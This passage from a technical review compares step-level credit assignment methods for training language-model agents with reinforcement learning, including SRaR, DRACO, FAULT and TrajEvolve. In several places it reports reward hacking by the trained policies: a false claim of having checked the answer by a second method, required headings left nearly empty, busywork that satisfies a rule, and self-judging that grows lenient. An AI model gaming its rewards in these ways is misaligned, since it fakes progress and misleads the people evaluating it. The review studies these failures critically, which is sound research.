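Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria while still making unsupported claims. The higher answer accuracy shows that the trained model learned something useful, but it doesn't show how much of the rise in rubric scores came from better reasoning.

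### Can a policy still game an item?

SRaR keeps rubric scores out of the average used for the outcome advantage, so one trace's inflated rubric score can't lower the advantage another trace gets for a right answer. Xie and colleagues claim that this separation removes the incentive to game the rubric, but a step can still receive a positive offset that it doesn't deserve.

Suppose a rubric has a bonus for confirming the answer by another method. One trace in a group of eight contains the sentence "a second method gives the same result" without using one, and the judge accepts it. If the other seven score zero at that step, the false claim gets an offset of +2.65. When half the group succeeds, a right answer gets only +1 and a wrong answer gets −1, so even in a failed trace the claim would end up with +1.65. Normalisation makes this worse because it magnifies rare differences, however small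 the item's budget.

The ablation also gives little support for separating the two rewards. Merging them into one score before assigning it to the relevant steps lowered the average by only 0.47 points, to 72.06, and the merged version did better on three of the six benchmarks.

The paper doesn't test whether the policy memorises its rubrics. It reports that the policy met more suggest items and made fewer of the listed mistakes as training went on, but these are scores on the training rubrics. The benchmark gains show that the policy learned more than the rubric items, but not how much of the rubric credit came from recall.

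Step credit could even make it easier for the model to recall rubric items. Many items include an exact intermediate result, such as 12 in the problem about x and y. A single score per trace spreads the reward for writing 12 over the whole solution, whereas SRaR concentrates it on the step that contains the number. But training made only about one and a half passes through the problems, if each batch held 128 of them, so the policy had few chances to learn any single rubric.

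*ARCO* (2026) proposes a test of whether a rubric describes the step it rewards. A judge sees a rubric and four actions from the same trace, and has to pick the action the rubric was written for. If the rubric contained only general advice, the judge would do no better than the 25% expected from guessing.

### Below the level of steps

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate how relevant each token in a response is to each criterion, without dividing the response into steps. If a prompt forbids formulas and the response includes one, the formula's tokens receive most of the penalty. The method is for following instructions, where a prompt may set many requirements at once.

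For each criterion, a token's reward is its relevance if the response meets the criterion, and the negative of its relevance if it doesn't. The program normalises these rewards within each response, averages them over the criteria, and adds half the result to the response's ordinary advantage. This doesn't require comparing steps from different traces.

In the running example, suppose each criterion is fully relevant to its own step and irrelevant elsewhere, and the ordinary reward is the share of criteria met. B's steps then get about −0.68, −0.68 and +0.02, and C's get +0.68, +0.68 and −0.02. The two cells that were wrong in the original table change sign, partly because this version doesn't check the answer separately. The halving steps get values near zero because each trace's overall score offsets its token scores.

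Across three models, the method raised the share of prompts where the response met every requirement by an average of 2.5 points over the strongest rubric rewards without token credit. But it depends on finding the right tokens. With random relevance scores, one model's accuracy on IFEval, a standard test of following instructions, fell from 83.0% to 70.4%. Misplaced credit was much worse than uniform credit, so SRaR's 80.7% agreement on steps seems a more serious limit than its good results suggest.

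Some failures can't be tied to a specific part of a response. One prompt required the response to start with "My Answer:", and when the response left out "My", the relevance scores were low throughout the text. No token corresponds to a missing word, and similarly, the missing 36 in trace B may not correspond to any step.

### Fixed steps in test generation

Some tasks divide into the same steps every time, so the steps don't have to be matched across attempts. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to find an input that triggers the bug in a faulty program and to predict the correct output. Every response has fixed headings for analysing the bug, designing a test and predicting the output, so the second step does the same job in every trace.

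The step scores come from a PRM, not a rubric, but the study compares several ways of using the same scores, which most of this work does not do. The figures are the share of 437 tasks on which a 7-billion-parameter policy both triggered the bug and predicted the output.

| Use of the PRM's scores | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO on outcomes only) | 25.17% |
| Last step's score for the whole trace | 23.80% |
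| Mean score for the whole trace | 24.71% |
| Product of scores for the whole trace | 25.86% |
| Lowest score for the whole trace | 26.77% |
| Each step's own score | 27.69% |

With step credit, the model solved 11 more tasks than with outcome rewards alone, but only four more than with the best way of combining the scores, which is too small a difference to show which of those two works better. Giving every step the trace's lowest score produced most of the benefit, which is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' argument for counting the worst step.

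These results also depend on withholding the step scores from any trace that doesn't fully succeed. When Gan and colleagues gave them to failed traces too, the share of tasks solved fell to 23.34%, below the share solved with outcome rewards alone. The policy had learned to write the required headings with almost nothing underneath, and the PRM could still score this favourably. SRaR also credits steps in failed traces but avoided that particular collapse, probably because an empty section can't easily meet an item that requires a specific result. However, this specificity also makes an item possible to memorise.

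Gan and colleagues use another method when the policy triggers the bug but predicts the wrong output. They run a correct program on the same input and give its output to a copy of the policy. They then train the policy, which doesn't receive that output, to match the copy's word probabilities along the policy's own failed trace. Adding this to outcome-only GRPO raised the share of tasks solved to 28.38%, slightly more than adding step scores had. Using both gave 28.83%. The method keeps the useful half of a failed attempt without needing a PRM to score it, but it requires a reference program that gives the right output for any input the policy generates.

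## Can steps be credited when no correct answer is known?

Gan and colleagues could run a correct program to find out what each test should output. Many agents work on tasks that have no such reference. A customer-service agent, for example, may take dozens of steps on one case, and writing a program that recognises a good outcome can be as hard as resolving the case.

Long tasks also make the credit problem worse. In the software experiments in *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a 9-billion-parameter model averaged 83.7 turns per trace, and GRPO gives every turn in a trace the same advantage. Even when a program can check for success, there may be none to find early in training. In *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 96.5% of the traces sampled from a 1.5-billion-parameter model on several long tasks failed, and 85.6% of the groups contained no success. Human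 annotators and a language model still found a useful signal in 72.2% of the actions in failed traces, but the criterion was lenient, since an action could qualify just by executing correctly.

Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, show why a policy can stay stuck. If a task needs ten right choices in a row and the policy makes each one half the time, it will need about 128 groups of eight traces, on average, to succeed once. Until then, it learns nothing from the task. Their fallback applies only when every trace in a group fails. It favours traces in which more of the steps lead to something the agent hasn't yet seen in that trace, so opening the same drawer repeatedly gets no credit. They point out that the agent must see enough of the environment to succeed, but that how much it has seen doesn't measure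 how close it is to success. When they resumed failed traces from where they had ended, the ones that had seen more did only slightly better, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Hou and colleagues use a stronger model to repair such groups. It picks a point in one failed trace and writes several short continuations, and the policy tries to finish the task from the end of each. The policy learns from the continuations that led to success. This raised scores by 2.8 to 9.8 points over GRPO. Like the repair methods for mathematics, this method needs a program that can check whether an attempt succeeded.

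### Credit from a judge's verdicts

Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, train agents without any success signal. The policy makes six attempts at each task, and GPT-5.4 does all the judging:

1. It proposes criteria from the task alone, then reads each trace and adds criteria, mainly for things that went wrong.
2. It merges the proposals into one rubric for the whole group.
3. It marks each trace as passing or failing each criterion, or marks the criterion as not applicable. It also cites the steps that decided each verdict.

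The program then drops any criterion that no trace failed, because that criterion doesn't help tell the traces apart. One task was to follow the artists of all the indie songs in the user's playlists. Its criteria included removing duplicate artists and using only the user's own playlists.

If a trace passes p of the remaining criteria and fails f, its reward is

$$R = \frac{p - f}{p + f}$$

GRPO turns the six rewards into advantages as usual. DRACO then redistributes each trace's advantage A among its steps. The quality Q_j of step j is the share of passes among the verdicts for which the judge cited that step. A step with no citations gets the average quality of the cited ones. The step's weight and advantage are

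$$w_j = \begin{cases} Q_j & \text{if } A \ge 0 \\ 1 - Q_j & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad a_j = A \cdot \frac{N\,w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}$$

where n_j is the number of tokens in the step and N is the number in all the steps together. Added up over all tokens, the advantages equal GRPO's total, so the method moves credit around without creating any. Dividing by n_j means that a step can't gain influence by being longer. Because no weight is negative, a step's advantage is either zero or has the same sign as the trace's.

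### The four attempts without an answer key

Suppose the running example uses the same rubric as the SRaR example, with one criterion each for the 36, the 50 and the 25. The judge has to work out these values itself. If the steps are equally long and the judge cites the matching step each time, the results are as follows.

| Trace | Passes | Fails | Reward | Trace advantage | Step advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
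| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | +1.34 | +1.34, +1.34, +1.34 |
| B | 1 | 2 | −1/3 | −0.45 | −0.67, −0.67, 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | +0.45 | +0.67, +0.67, 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | −1 | −1.34 | −1.34, −1.34, −1.34 |

Failed trace C now ranks above lucky trace B. Training discourages B's 34 and its false addition and encourages C's correct 36 and 50, so both wrong cells in the first section's table change sign.

The zeros show the drawback of keeping the trace's sign. B's halving of 50 is correct, but a good step in a trace judged below average can only avoid a penalty, not earn a reward. C's halving mistake goes unpenalized because C is above average. Gandhi and colleagues accept this drawback because keeping the sign prevents a mistaken judge from turning a reward into a penalty, or the reverse, within a trace.

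Dropping the criteria that every trace met can also undo the protection for good steps. Suppose the group is three copies of A and one of C. Every trace reaches 36 and 50, so the program drops those two criteria and keeps only the one about halving. C's good steps then have no citations and take on the quality of C's mistake, which is 0. All three of C's steps get −1.73, as they would if the reward depended only on the answer.

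In one real trace, the policy passed two criteria and failed three, for a reward of −0.2. The rest of the group did worse on average, so training reinforced the trace. The judge cited two of the trace's seven steps for two failures and one pass each. Those steps still got a positive advantage, but their total advantage was only a third of the two best steps'. The quality of those best steps depended on a single verdict for a broad criterion that covered six of the seven steps. Such thin evidence is normal, since the median step in the training run had one citation.

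### Step credit and changing rubrics

Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps that an agent operates by writing code. They tested it on AppWorld's normal set (168 tasks) and challenge set (417 tasks), and on 97 banking cases from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark not used in training. For comparison, they also trained with a rubric of 21 general criteria that was the same for every task, and with AppWorld's own success checks.

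| Training | AppWorld normal | AppWorld challenge | τ-bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 49.7% | 15.8% | 41.2 |
| Success checks, no rubric | 80.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% | 51.0 |
| Fixed rubric, one score per trace | 81.1% | 60.5% | 19.4% | 52.7 |
| Fixed rubric, step credit | 81.9% | 59.4% | 18.7% | 52.0 |
| Changing rubrics, one score per trace | 82.1% | 59.3% | 19.7% | 53.3 |
| Changing rubrics, step credit (DRACO) | 85.3% | 61.5% | 20.4% | 55.7 |
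| DRACO with the policy as its own judge | 81.1% | 61.0% | 21.1% | 52.1 |

For each test set, the average also includes a stricter AppWorld measure that counts a scenario as solved only if the agent completes every task in it.

Step credit helped only when combined with changing rubrics, where it raised the average by 2.4 points. With the fixed rubric, the average fell by 0.7 points. Much of this difference comes from the formula, which treats all steps alike when a trace passes every criterion or fails every one. The run with the fixed rubric barely tested step credit, because the policy was soon passing about 95% of the criteria. Step credit had no effect on 76.4% of the traces over that whole run and on more than 90% in the last quarter of training, compared with 48.1% over the whole run with changing rubrics.

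The comparison also changes two things at once, because the changing rubrics are both new each time and specific to each task. In the DRACO run, 84.4% of the criteria applied to only one task. Xie and colleagues' step-wise rubrics never changed, but each was written for a single problem, and step credit helped there too. Specific criteria may therefore matter more than changing ones. Training with a fixed rubric for each task would test this.

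Nearly half of the 2.4-point gain comes from the stricter measure on the normal set, which rose from 64.9% to 70.6%. On the challenge set, the fixed rubric without step credit did best on that measure, with 42.4% against DRACO's 40.7%. The gain on τ-bench is less than one case. Each setting had only one training run, and Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how much results vary between runs.

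DRACO probably beat training on real success checks because those checks give only one bit of information per trace, while GPT-5.4 adds outside information about what went wrong in each attempt. Gandhi and colleagues also ran a control with random rewards, which reached 74.0% on the normal set, so about 4.6 points of DRACO's 15.9-point gain over the untrained model could come from reinforcement learning with almost any reward.

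### The policy as its own judge

When the policy wrote the criteria and did the judging itself, the average was 52.1, slightly above the 51.0 from success checks. This version doesn't rely on a stronger model and cut the cost of judging from $1,607 to $316, but it lost most of DRACO's advantage over the fixed rubric.

To find the policy's weaknesses as a judge, the team gave it the same tasks that GPT-5.4 had done during training. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 89.4% of verdicts, but its errors were nearly all lenient. It failed only 1.3% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had passed, but passed 30.4% of those that GPT-5.4 had failed. This share of wrongly passed criteria rose from 22.1% early in training to 34.9% late in training. The policy was also poor at selecting criteria. When merging proposals, it kept 15.3 criteria per group, compared with 6.3 for GPT-5.4, and every trace passed most of the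 extra ones. These measurements come from a single quick reading, whereas the version in the table reasoned before each verdict and passed a criterion only if three readings all agreed.

Better test scores also don't show that the credit reaches the right steps. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that training can improve a policy even if it credits the wrong steps. The decisive step is hard to find. The best configuration in *FALAT* (2026), a method built to find it, identified the exact step in 46.0% of algorithm-generated traces and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones. A simple test would be to shuffle the judge's citations among the steps of each trace. If training with the shuffled citations improved the policy just as much, the gains couldn't come from accurate credit.

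### Three methods that need a success check

Three other methods from late 2026 give separate credit to steps in failed traces, but all use a success signal in training. They can therefore help when every trace fails, but not when nobody can tell whether a trace succeeded.

| Method | Where step credit comes from | How it uses success | ALFWorld | Own GRPO run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model | A model's estimate of whether each step made progress | In the reward, and shown to the model | 90.0% | 66.3% |
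| FAULT | The policy's diagnosis of its own errors | In the reward, shown to the policy, and used to price errors | 91.0% | 71.6% |
| TrajEvolve | Replays of successful traces with steps removed, and a trained error finder for failures | In the reward, and to judge each replay | 92.2% | 78.1% |

ALFWorld is a text game in which an agent does household tasks, such as heating a potato and putting it away. The methods can't be ranked by their scores, because the studies used different test sets and one used a larger policy. Even the two studies that trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model reported very different results for ordinary GRPO.

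### Asking whether each step made progress

A decision model answers yes-or-no questions with a probability and writes no text. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, show one the full log of a trace and ask, for each step, whether it made progress toward completing the task. If p is the answer for a step, the credit added to that step's ordinary advantage is

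$$c = \frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\ 0.1)}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all the steps in the group.

Suppose the group is trace C and three copies of D, so the outcome advantage is zero everywhere. If the decision model gives C's 36 and 50 a probability of 0.9 and every other step 0.1, the two good steps get +2.24 and the rest get −0.45. DRACO would give C's steps +2.60, +2.60 and 0. The decision model can penalise C's mistake while rewarding the steps before it because its credit doesn't have to match the sign of the trace's advantage.

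In the first round of training, all eight traces failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and in 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. In those nine ALFWorld groups, steps that went somewhere new, opened something or handled an object made up 21% of all steps, but 93% of the tenth of steps that received the most credit. Adding this credit to GRPO raised the success rate by 23.7 points on ALFWorld and 13.1 on WebShop.

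Fan and colleagues also replaced the decision model with a simple rule that credited any step that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier one. After 60 rounds, success in familiar rooms was 11.4%, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 72.1% with the decision model. The policy had learned to look around, check its inventory and examine objects, which satisfied the rule but didn't help with the task.

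A different problem arose in WebShop. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases averaged a score of 0.08, while searches averaged 0.46. Comparing every step with the group's average then taught the agent not to buy. In a pilot, purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 episodes after only three rounds. Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches.

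On ALFWorld, the kind of step explained 39% of the variation in the decision model's scores and the trace's outcome only 7%. This suggests that the model does not mainly favour steps from successful traces, even though it is given each trace's outcome. The model is closed and its training data are unknown, which is a larger uncertainty. The experiments also cover just one small policy and two simulated environments, a narrow basis for the paper's title.

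### Letting the policy diagnose its errors

In *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the policy reads its own finished trace and the outcome, then lists the errors. Each entry gives the error type, the step and an exact quotation, and a program rejects entries whose quotation doesn't appear in that step. The policy first learns the format from diagnoses by GPT-5.6 Sol.

A diagnosis doesn't show how much an error matters, so the program estimates a price for each type from 0 to 1. It compares successful and failed traces of the same task, and gives higher prices to errors that are more strongly associated with failure. If x_k is the number of errors of type k per step and w_k is their price, the trace's total penalty P and the share δ_t that falls on step t are

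$$P = \lambda \min\Big(1, \sum_k w_k x_k\Big) \qquad\qquad \delta_t = P\,\frac{h_t}{\sum_r h_r}$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and h_t is the total price of the errors at step t.

Suppose each trace in the group of C and three copies of D has a penalty of 0.1, all of it on the first mistake. Subtracting the group's average gives −0.067 to each mistake and +0.033 to every other step. (The full method also compares steps taken in similar situations.) D's correct addition and halving therefore get a small reward, which they can't get from methods that credit only a good prefix.

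FAULT is less useful against lucky successes because Zhu and colleagues cap the penalty so that, when steps are compared across the group, every step of a successful trace scores higher than any step of a failed one. Trace B's false addition would lose some credit but still score above trace C's correct 36.

On ALFWorld, FAULT got a usable signal from 95% of groups, including every all-failure group, compared with 41% for GRPO. The threshold for "usable" was low, at 5% of the typical signal in a group with mixed results. The diagnoses also often misplaced the error. The step with the largest penalty matched the one a separate judge considered decisive in only 82 of 300 failed traces. Before reinforcement learning began, the policy located the main error to within two steps 48% of the time, short of the team's 60% target.

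When a policy diagnoses its own errors, training can reward it for overlooking them. Zhu and colleagues remove the direct incentive by never using the reward to train the text of the diagnoses, although the same network writes both the actions and the diagnoses. They found no sign of growing leniency, as the share of reference errors that the policy reported rose from 66% to 71% during training. It is less clear which parts of the method raised the ALFWorld score, because several ablation runs changed more than one thing.

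### Replaying a trace with steps removed

*TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a step in a successful trace was needed by removing it, along with any later steps that it made possible, and running the rest again. If the task still succeeds, the removed steps were redundant. Suppose an agent opens a cabinet, walks to the bathroom, walks back and takes clothes from the cabinet. Removing only the walk back would make the last action fail, so the test has to remove both walks to show that they were unnecessary.

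The test measures whether a step was needed for success, not whether it was sound. If trace B could be replayed without its false addition, the answer would no longer be 25, so the false addition would count as necessary. The test also can't assess steps that only gather information, because removing them doesn't change the environment. Wen and colleagues count all such steps as necessary. They say these steps are rare in ALFWorld and WebShop, but the steps include the looking and examining that Fan and colleagues' policy learned to overuse.

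Replaying a failed trace with a step removed reveals little, because the attempt had already failed. The method instead uses a small model, trained only on replays of successful traces, to predict which steps in a failed trace are redundant. The first step that is invalid or predicted to be redundant counts as the first error, and every step before it gets a bonus of 0.5. In the group of C and three copies of D, a perfect error finder would give +0.5 to both C's 36 and C's 50, and 0 to all other steps. But in the successful traces used for training, a redundant step is one that the agent could have skipped, and a decisive mistake in a failed trace may look quite different.

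*TrajEvolve* also edits old traces by cutting redundant steps, correcting invalid actions or restarting just before an error. It runs the edited versions and trains on them alongside new attempts. In the ablation, removing trace editing hurt performance more than removing step credit did, so much of the method's lead over GRPO probably comes from training on better traces.
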